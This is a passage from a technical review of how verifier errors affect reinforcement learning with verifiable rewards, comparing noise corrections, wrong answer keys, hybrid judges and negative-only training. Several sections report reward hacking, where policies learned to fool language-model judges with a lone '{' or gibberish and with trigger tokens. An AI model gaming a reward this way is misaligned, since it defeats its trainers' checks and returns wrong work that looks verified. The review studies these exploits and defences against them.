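| APPS (code) | Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| APPS (code) | Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

The largest gains were 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 points on code. Llama-3.2-1B's gain on code amounts to about five of the 3,765 test problems.

The estimated rates don't seem to describe the errors during training very well. AceMath-7B-RM has the higher J, so training with it should have worked better, but both policies scored lower with it, with or without correction. The estimated rates for Llama3.1-8B-ORM, 0.22 and 0.32, are close to the injected rates of 0.2 and 0.3, but without correction Llama-3.2-1B scored 64.0% with this reward model and 53.0% with the injected errors. One possible reason is that the calibration set contains artificially corrupted answers instead of the policy's own mistakes.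 Another is that a reward model gives the same response the same verdict every time, whereas the injected errors are independent each time.

### An accidental measure of chance

El Mansouri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B with three versions of GRPO: one with raw rewards, one with surrogate rewards and the ordinary standard deviation, and one with surrogate rewards and their variance-adjusted divisor, √Z.

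| Source of errors | Raw reward | Surrogate only | Surrogate with √Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected, ρ+ = 0.2, ρ− = 0.1 | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

They conclude from the reward-model results that the surrogate alone degrades performance and that the variance adjustment is necessary. But GRPO cancels the surrogate, so the "raw reward" and "surrogate only" runs are equivalent. The 3.7-point gap between them with Llama3.1-8B-ORM shows how much equivalent runs can differ because of chance or implementation details.

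The variance adjustment gained 2.2 to 2.8 points over the raw reward, which is less than 3.7 points. It scored higher in all three comparisons, which is mild evidence that it helps, but one run per setting can't establish that. The best corrected run reached 79.1% with a reward model whose estimated J was 0.46, slightly above the 78.4% that GRPO reached with error-free rewards, which also suggests that differences of a few points mean little here.

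### Less noise or better settings?

The Dr. GRPO results are more consistent. The corrected run won all 22 comparisons in the two tables above, which is very unlikely by chance alone. But the improvement can't come from recognising bad verdicts, because the correction divides every advantage in the run by the same J. A positive rescaling of the whole update can be absorbed into the learning rate, as *SocialRL* (2026), which analyses GRPO for training on conversations, points out about another constant factor.

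Other results from El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected runs had poor settings. Without errors, Qwen3-0.6B reached 78.4% with GRPO and 74.3% with Dr. GRPO. GRPO divides advantages by a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, which makes them roughly twice as large or more, although it also changes the weight of each prompt. Uncorrected GRPO beat corrected Dr. GRPO with Llama3.1-8B-ORM (76.5% against 74.9%) and was slightly behind it with AceMath-7B-RM (72.4% against 73.2%).

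Their main runs also lacked the usual limit on probability changes. In a shorter test of 50 steps, they trained Llama-3.2-1B with and without such a limit. Each cell gives accuracy without and then with the correction:

| ρ+ / ρ− | No limit | Usual PPO limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.2 | 51.3 → 58.0 | 57.0 → 61.0 | 50.3 → 51.4 |
| 0.2 / 0.3 | 47.0 → 52.8 | 53.8 → 58.8 | 43.6 → 44.4 |
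| 0.3 / 0.4 | 41.8 → 47.4 | 48.5 → 56.2 | 34.4 → 33.1 |

Adding the usual limit to an uncorrected run raised accuracy by 5.7 to 6.8 points, and the correction alone raised it by 5.6 to 6.7. The limit, a standard setting that uses no error rates, therefore helped as much as the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues note that the correction still helped when the usual limit was in place, so one doesn't replace the other. Under the tight limit, the correction's benefit nearly vanished. This may be because the correction works by letting the policy move further, but a tight limit slows all learning, which could also explain the result.

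AdamW cancels any constant factor in the update, so a larger step size is not a complete explanation either. The correction can then act only through the KL penalty, which is weak at 0.01, and through gradient clipping, which these runs applied at a length of 1. Clipping may matter more than usual here because, without a limit on probability changes, a few updates can be extremely large. The correction then gives the ordinary, unclipped updates more weight relative to these outliers. Lowering the clipping threshold would test this conjecture.

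Llama-3.2-1B did better with corrected errors than with no errors. Step size does not explain this either, because the corrected update has the same average as the error-free one. The remaining explanations are that the noise itself may add useful exploration, or that the error-free run was unusually poor.

The control that takes the least compute is the uncorrected run with its KL coefficient and clipping threshold multiplied by J. At ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, this gives a KL coefficient of 0.007 and a clipping threshold of 0.7. A broader comparison would tune the learning rate, KL coefficient and clipping threshold separately for corrected, uncorrected and error-free training, with several seeds each. If the best uncorrected run matched the best corrected run, knowing the error rates would have helped only in choosing the settings.

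El Mansouri and colleagues varied the limit on probability changes but report no runs with a different learning rate or KL coefficient. Gupta and Joshi mention no such control runs in their survey.

### Forward correction and appeals

Cai and colleagues trained maths models with GRPO and found that both backward and forward correction improved on uncorrected training. Forward correction learned faster and remained stable at higher error rates.

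Gupta and Joshi report that when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, they report that the gain over a rule-based reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Cai and colleagues report that forward correction outperformed competing methods when a small model rechecked rejected answers to estimate the false negative rate.

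Uncorrected errors also hurt performance outside maths. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. A positive J predicts slower learning but not the loss of an unrelated ability, so something else must also have gone wrong in those runs.

The gain of 10.8 points with format-dependent errors is surprising, because such errors violate the assumption behind the correction. A correct answer in a rejected format still gets a negative multiplier. One possible explanation is that forward correction tends to increase entropy, and a policy that varies its answers more may produce one in an accepted format sooner.

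The improvement from backward correction also needs explaining, since GRPO's normalisation would cancel a correction applied to the rewards. Gupta and Joshi say they apply both corrections after the normalisation, which would avoid this. The backward correction would still rescale and shift the advantages by fixed amounts, so the question about settings applies to it too.

### Wrong answer keys

A matcher can work perfectly and still give wrong verdicts if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case. They began with a dataset that Shao and colleagues had built for their work on spurious rewards, in which the keys were supposedly wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of 20 keys that Zhu and Kang checked, 8 were actually correct, so they cleaned the whole set:

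1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, because the original key often gave only one of several.
2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong key with that list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that Math-Verify had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 random results, added any errors to GPT-5's instructions and repeated the process with a new sample.

The final sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. Cleaning removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Earlier experiments on "100% wrong" data therefore included a good deal of correct data.

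Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set for three passes, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on problems from the AIME maths competition and 8.5 points lower on problems from the AMC competition. The policy did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

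These keys were easy for the policy to match because they were its own mistakes. Its average training reward was 149% higher than with correct keys. Its outputs also became less varied, and with several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's.

Next, they made half of the keys wrong and tested five alternatives to plain GRPO, including forward correction with the true error rates. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with correct keys. The test could have missed small benefits, because its two years of AIME contain only 60 problems, each worth 1.7 points. But forward correction clearly did not recover the loss, even with the true error rates.

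The correction assumes that every correct response has the same chance of being rejected. But when a prompt's answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response and accepts every response that repeats the key's mistake. Suppose that 6 of 16 responses to such a prompt are correct, 5 give the key's wrong answer and 5 give other wrong answers. Then ρ− is 1, ρ+ is 0.5 and J is −0.5, whereas J is 1 on prompts with correct keys.

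If the overall ρ− is 0.5, forward correction weights accepted responses by 0.5 and rejected ones by −0.5 on every prompt. On the prompt with the wrong key, it reinforces the five responses that match the key and penalizes all six correct answers.

Forward correction would still fail on this prompt even with separate rates for it. A ρ− of 1 gives multipliers of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for rejected ones, which encourages the mistake. Backward correction would give −1 to accepted responses and +1 to rejected ones. These rewards have the right average, but they favor the five other wrong answers as much as the correct ones. A trainer who knew which keys were wrong could leave those prompts out.

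*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* adds that a wrong answer key influences training only if the policy can produce that wrong answer. If no response matches the key, plain GRPO makes no update, but forward correction would lower the probability of even the correct responses.

*DE-Venus* (2026) tests this distinction on Qwen3-4B-Base, with 10% to 90% of the keys wrong. Its method replaces suspect keys during training without using error rates. The method improved average accuracy in every setting, by as much as 8.8 points when the wrong keys were answers the policy was unlikely to give. It recovered little accuracy when 90% of the keys were the policy's own mistakes.

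Keys that the policy rarely matches can still do harm. When Zhu and Kang used random keys, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. The damage may come from chance matches, since a single match in a group of 16 gets a GRPO advantage of 3.87 and nothing else earns a reward on such prompts.

Zhu and Kang found similar losses with natural errors when training models to translate questions into SQL, a database query language. They checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and corrected 372. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original set and, separately, on the corrected set. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original set. Forward correction did not consistently help. Models trained with it on the original set were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on the corrected set, and on GPT-OSS-120B it did significantly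 worse than plain GRPO. One reason may be that it makes correct answers less likely when they do not match the answer key.

These results are compatible with the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found for randomly reversed rewards. In their experiments, the reward errors changed each time a prompt came up, so correct answers still earned more on average, whereas a wrong answer key favours the same mistake on every pass.

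### Corrections that use more than error rates

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) base a newer correction on the limits of what a verifier's verdicts can reveal. They consider a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. The training record contains only the verifier's verdicts, so it would be the same whether an accepted response was right or wrong. They prove that no method using this record alone can guarantee fewer false positives without risking the loss of correct responses. Adding two error rates to the record would not solve the problem, because the rates don't show which acceptances are wrong.

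Their method therefore audits some accepted responses to learn whether they are correct. It uses the results to add a term to the update that makes false positives less likely and correct responses more likely. This term must outweigh the verifier's push toward false positives. In their experiment with a language model, correctness fell while the verifier's reward rose, and the audit-based correction reversed the decline. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested the rate-based backward or forward corrections against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

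*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers instead of corrections, in a much larger set of experiments. These used more than 11,000 GPU-hours to train Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. Language-model judges scored each response against several weighted criteria. On the medical tasks, the judge GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the policy trained with Grok 4.20.

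GRPO learns from how whole responses rank within a group, and agreement on separate criteria does not show whether a judge gets that ranking right. Error rates measured on a fixed set of responses have the same weakness, so correcting this kind of reward might require more than one pair of error rates.

### How far the evidence reaches

El Mansouri and colleagues' largest model has 4 billion parameters, and each of their experiments took 10 to 20 hours on one GPU. Only Zhu and Kang's SQL experiments tested a rate-based correction on much larger models, and it failed. Those runs were short (roughly 90 updates, if each used 64 examples) and trained only a small set of added weights.

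The tasks are also limited to maths problems with a short final answer, small programs and database queries. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in agentic tasks, where a model takes many actions before the verifier judges the result.

El Mansouri and colleagues used one seed per setting, whereas Rad and colleagues averaged results over five in their study of uncorrected errors. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. More variety matters because gains can differ widely even within one model family. El Mansouri and colleagues' largest and smallest gains with injected errors, 15.5 and 0.5 points, both came from Llama models.

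The survey lists only the papers by Cai and El Mansouri and their colleagues as corrections based on error rates, and it names no developer that has adopted one. It does discuss a developer's choice of verifier, reporting that DeepSeek-R1's creators preferred rule-based rewards because these are harder to exploit.

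## Repairing the verifier or the labels instead of the reward

Corrections based on error rates change the reward for each verdict but not the verdict. If a matcher rejects all eight responses to a prompt when three are correct, all eight still get the same reward, and the group has no effect under GRPO or Dr. GRPO. A second verifier that recognises the three correct responses would let the group contribute to training. A trainer can also replace the verifier, correct the answer key, or learn only from the kind of verdict that is reliable.

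### Combining two verifiers

A trainer with two verifiers, A and B, can accept a response if either accepts it, or only if both do. If their errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| Rule | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept if either accepts | ρA− · ρB− | 1 − (1 − ρA+)(1 − ρB+) |
| Accept only if both accept | 1 − (1 − ρA−)(1 − ρB−) | ρA+ · ρB+ |

Accepting a response when either of two verifiers accepts it loses a correct response only if both are wrong, but lets an incorrect response through if even one is wrong. Requiring both to accept has the opposite effect.

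These are the results for the two verifiers that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500:

| Verifier | ρ+ | ρ− | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 |
| Language model | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.502 |
| Either accepts | 0.336 | 0.017 | 0.647 |
| Both accept | 0 | 0.249 | 0.751 |

Letting the model overrule any of the rule-based checker's rejections removes 84% of the false negatives, but J falls from about 0.90 for the checker alone to about 0.65. If the policy solves 20% of its problems, 58% of the responses accepted this way are wrong, while the checker alone accepts no wrong ones.

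Consulting model B on matcher A's rejections recovers a share ρA−(1 − ρB−) of the correct responses and accepts a further share (1 − ρA+)ρB+ of the incorrect ones. J rises only if the first share is larger. On MATH-500 the first is 0.087 and the second is 0.336, so the model would need a false positive rate below about 9% to raise J. The same model could still be useful where matchers reject more correct answers. If a matcher rejected half of the correct answers to science questions and the model's error rates stayed the same, consulting the model would raise J from 0.50 to 0.58.

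Independence is a generous assumption. If two verifiers make an error with probabilities a and b, and the correlation between their errors is c, the probability that both err on the same response is

ab + c·√(a(1 − a)·b(1 − b)).

If the verifiers' false negatives had a correlation of 0.3, the combined false negative rate on MATH-500 would be about 0.05 instead of 0.017. Similarly, requiring both verifiers to accept an answer filters out fewer wrong answers when they share false positives. Two judges that each accept 30% of wrong answers would both accept 9% if their errors were independent, but 19.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

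Huang and colleagues measured this effect on a strong model's responses to problems from DeepscaleR, a maths training set. Qwen2.5-7B, acting as a judge, rejected 6% of correct responses overall, but 41% of the correct responses that a rule-based checker had already rejected. In total, 2.6% of correct responses were rejected by both, compared with the 0.4% expected if their errors were independent. Answers that are hard for a parser to read are often also hard for a model to compare.

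In the extreme case, two verifiers compare responses with the same wrong answer key and make the same mistake, so neither way of combining them helps.

### Rechecking every rejection

Cai and colleagues use appeals to recheck a sample of rejections and estimate an error rate. *TinyV* describes a small model that rechecks every rejection and changes the verdict when it finds a correct answer. This is the "either accepts" rule, with the checker that needs less compute running first so that the model only processes answers that checker has rejected.

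TinyV is a verifier fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 159,000 labelled answers, half correct and half wrong. Some were real answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, and others were synthetic rewrites of correct answers. Larger language models supplied the labels. TinyV takes the question, the answer key and the policy's answer, and outputs only "True" or "False". Policies trained with a variant that reasons before answering were similarly good, but each run took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

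The TinyV paper trained two policies with GRPO on 5,000 maths problems, one with TinyV and one without. It also introduced HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 questions.

| Policy | Test set | Rule-based checker | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7 | 69.1 |
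| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The gains average 2.6 and 2.8 points over all four benchmarks, and TinyV adds only 6% to the time per training step. But most of the improvement comes from HardVerify-Math, whose questions all have a correct answer that the rule-based checker rejects. The researchers also picked training problems that had produced false negatives, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary data. On the other hand, they graded the three standard benchmarks with the same rule-based checker that trained the baseline policy. That favours the baseline, because its training more strongly rewarded the formats this checker accepts.

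The study also shows how false negatives waste training data. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight responses on about half of the prompts, but when larger models relabelled the responses, only 35% of prompts had no correct response. Corrections based on error rates cannot recover the other roughly 15% of prompts, which had at least one correct response that the checker rejected.

Gupta and Joshi point out that the study doesn't give TinyV's own false positive rate. That rate determines whether rechecking raises J. It matters most on hard prompts, where even a 5% rate would produce at least one false acceptance in 34% of groups with eight wrong responses.

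### More accurate judges and better policies

Huang and colleagues also used a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks whatever the rule-based checker rejects. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and varied the language model in the verifier. "Recall" below is the share of correct answers the rule-based checker rejected that the language model then accepts, averaged over four maths datasets. The other columns give the best checkpoint's accuracy after training on DeepscaleR, on Skywork-OR1 (another maths set), and on general science questions.

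| Model that rechecks rejections | Recall | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier, another fine-tuned judge | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The untrained judge added 2.3 points on DeepscaleR for 25.7% more training time, and the gap did not close with further training. It adds more training time than TinyV partly because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict. The judge would have been a poor verifier on its own, since it rejected 23% of all correct answers to DeepscaleR problems. When the rule-based checker ran first, the two together rejected only 3%.

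Huang and colleagues fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, which improved its offline recall and raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. In the run on DeepscaleR, however, the fine-tuned judge's rewards diverged from the oracle reward (GPT-4o's verdicts) near step 450. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. In one case where the reference answer was 0.3, the judge treated "{" as a set containing 0.3 and concluded that the two were equal. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions.

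Huang and colleagues measured this weakness directly, without training a policy, by giving the judges answers built from 13 kinds of misleading text. The fine-tuned judge accepted 18.8% of them on average, compared with 12.3% before fine-tuning. This test is a useful addition to ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't reliably predict exploitation. Single symbols fooled the judge without fine-tuning 23.6% of the time, yet no policy exploited this flaw. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find it, in which case a stronger one might.

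Size helps on average but is not a guarantee. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the misleading answers, while the maths-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0%.

The most robust judges in this test come from *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and were trained to return a verdict without writing out any reasoning. The training data consisted of 43,204 labelled examples, including multiple-choice and short-answer questions as well as maths. The xVerify judges were over 95% accurate, even on benchmarks and models absent from the training data. The version with 3 billion parameters accepted only 0.4% of the misleading answers. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict.

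They also trained a policy with this judge in the hybrid. The training reward never exceeded the oracle reward by more than 0.004, so the policy clearly had not learned to fool the judge. It scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% with the rule-based checker alone, but the gain is uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems.

Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also note that policies learned to put their answers in a box, the format Math-Verify expects. This may explain much of the discrepancy, because awkwardly formatted answers become rarer during training but remain in a fixed test set. A trainer can get some of the same benefit by simply asking for the expected format in the prompt.

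A judge's accuracy still matters when it is low. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

If a policy has already found a trigger, a trainer can fine-tune the judge to reject it. In Gupta and Joshi's experiment with ten random seeds, this cut the average number of false positives during a run from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found other tokens that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. For the logic puzzles on which policies guessed labels without finding the rule, a checker that tests the rule itself kept the training reward close to the oracle reward. This kind of repair closes a whole class of loopholes, but someone has to design it for each task.

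### Learning only from rejections

Test suites have the opposite problem to answer matchers. If the tests are valid, a suite's rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not. Besides repairing the suites that accept the most wrong responses, a trainer can stop rewarding accepted responses and only discourage rejected ones. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a training method called NOPO in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*.

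They measure how one-sided a verifier is with three quantities:

- **q_neg** is the share of rejected responses that are truly wrong.
- **q_pos** is the share of accepted responses that are nevertheless wrong.
- **r_neg** is the share of wrong responses that the verifier rejects, which equals 1 − ρ+.

A verifier is one-sided if q_neg is close to 1 while q_pos is well above zero. Unlike ρ+ and ρ−, q_neg and q_pos depend on how often the policy succeeds. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the public tests had q_neg = 100%, q_pos = 20.7% and r_neg = 91.3% for the untrained Qwen3-4B.

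NOPO assigns each rejected response y a loss taken from work on making models forget unwanted text:

L(y) = (2/β) · log(1 + exp(β·Δ)), where Δ = log π(y) − log π_ref(y).

Here π is the current policy and π_ref is the starting model. Minimising the loss pushes down the log-probability of y with a strength of 2/(1 + exp(−β·Δ)), where β (0.1 in the experiments) controls how quickly the push weakens. The strength is 1 at the start, when Δ is zero, and falls to 0.24 when Δ is −20. In a 1,000-token response, Δ reaches −20 once each token is about 2% less likely, so the push weakens fairly early.

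If the verifier accepts c of the G responses in a group, NOPO also multiplies the loss of every rejected response by c/G, so a group with no accepted responses has no effect. Xu and colleagues include this weight because making a group of failed responses less likely doesn't show which responses the policy should produce instead.

In the same group, Dr. GRPO gives each rejected response an advantage of 0 − c/G, which equals NOPO's initial multiplier. NOPO keeps the half of Dr. GRPO's update that acts on rejected responses and drops the half that reinforces accepted ones. Without the weight and the weakening push, NOPO would be forward correction with ρ− = 0.

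This connection casts doubt on how well NOPO resists false positives. Lowering the probability of rejected responses raises the probability of all others, including wrong ones that the verifier accepts. Averaged over many groups, NOPO's initial update for a prompt equals the Dr. GRPO update multiplied by F, the share of responses that the verifier accepts. A phrase that makes the verifier accept wrong responses should therefore become more common under either method, though perhaps more slowly under NOPO. Xu and colleagues did not test this by planting such a phrase.

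Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were trained on three sets of programming problems, one of logic puzzles and one of maths problems, with 16 responses per prompt. Averaged over the five sets, the smaller model solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts after NOPO, compared with 48.9% after GRPO and 46.9% before training. For the larger model, the figures were 52.1%, 48.3% and 44.9%. These runs used the same problems for training and testing, but training used only the incomplete checks. NOPO also did better on new problems. After training on CodeContests, Qwen3-4B solved 29.5% of the problems in three other programming sets within 16 attempts with NOPO, compared with 23.3% with GRPO.

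The number of attempts makes a large difference. These are the percentages of CodeContests problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once:

| Attempts | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| 16 | 41.2 | 43.8 | 50.5 |
| 512 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 67.0 |

The GRPO policy is clearly better for someone who wants a single answer. NOPO barely improves the first attempt but makes the attempts more varied, as expected from an update that only lowers probabilities. Xu and colleagues also had to watch for runaway entropy and use the last checkpoint before it occurred.

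It is therefore uncertain how much of the gain comes from distrusting acceptances. For Qwen3-4B, NOPO's advantage over GRPO was 6.7 points on CodeContests, where 20.7% of the accepted responses were wrong, but only 3.6 points on TACO, another programming set, where 64.5% were wrong. However, the false positive rate on CodeContests fell from 8.7% to 7.6% with NOPO and rose with GRPO. Training both methods with the full test suites would help distinguish the explanations. If NOPO still led by as much over many attempts, unreliable acceptances would not explain its advantage.

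NOPO should fail when the verifier rejects few wrong answers, since it then has little to learn from. On the maths problems, where each model judged its own solutions, the smaller model rejected only 12.5% of its wrong ones and the larger only 8.8%. NOPO finished 0.9 points ahead of GRPO with the smaller model and 0.5 points behind with the larger.

It should also fail when rejections are unreliable, because it penalizes wrongly rejected answers as much as wrong ones. This makes it unsuitable for strict answer matchers and datasets with many wrong answer keys.

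### Which remedy suits which error

The table compares the remedies for four situations. Some entries rest on a single study, and the gains can't be compared across studies because the models and tasks differ.

| Situation | What has helped | What has not helped, or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors with known rates | Backward correction (El Mansouri and colleagues) and forward correction (Cai and colleagues); more responses per prompt | More responses did not close the gap to an accurate verifier in most runs (Mitsuhashi and colleagues); nobody has compared the corrections with well-tuned uncorrected training |
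| Unknown error rates | Rechecking rejections with a model (*TinyV*; Huang and colleagues); estimating ρ− from appeals (Cai and colleagues); learning only from reliable rejections, if several attempts are allowed (Xu and colleagues) | Repeating a deterministic check, which returns the same verdict each time; learning only from rejections when the verifier catches few wrong answers |
| Wrong answer keys | Relabelling the data (Zhu and Kang); replacing suspect keys during training, if the policy rarely gives the wrong answers in them (*DE-Venus*) | Forward correction, even with the true rates (Zhu and Kang); a second verifier that uses the same key cannot help |
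| Exploitable false positives | A trusted checker on some training steps (Egashira and colleagues); audits of accepted responses (Moya and colleagues); fine-tuning the judge on known triggers (Gupta and Joshi) | Choosing a judge by its offline accuracy (Huang and colleagues); nobody has tested backward or forward correction here (Gupta and Joshi) |
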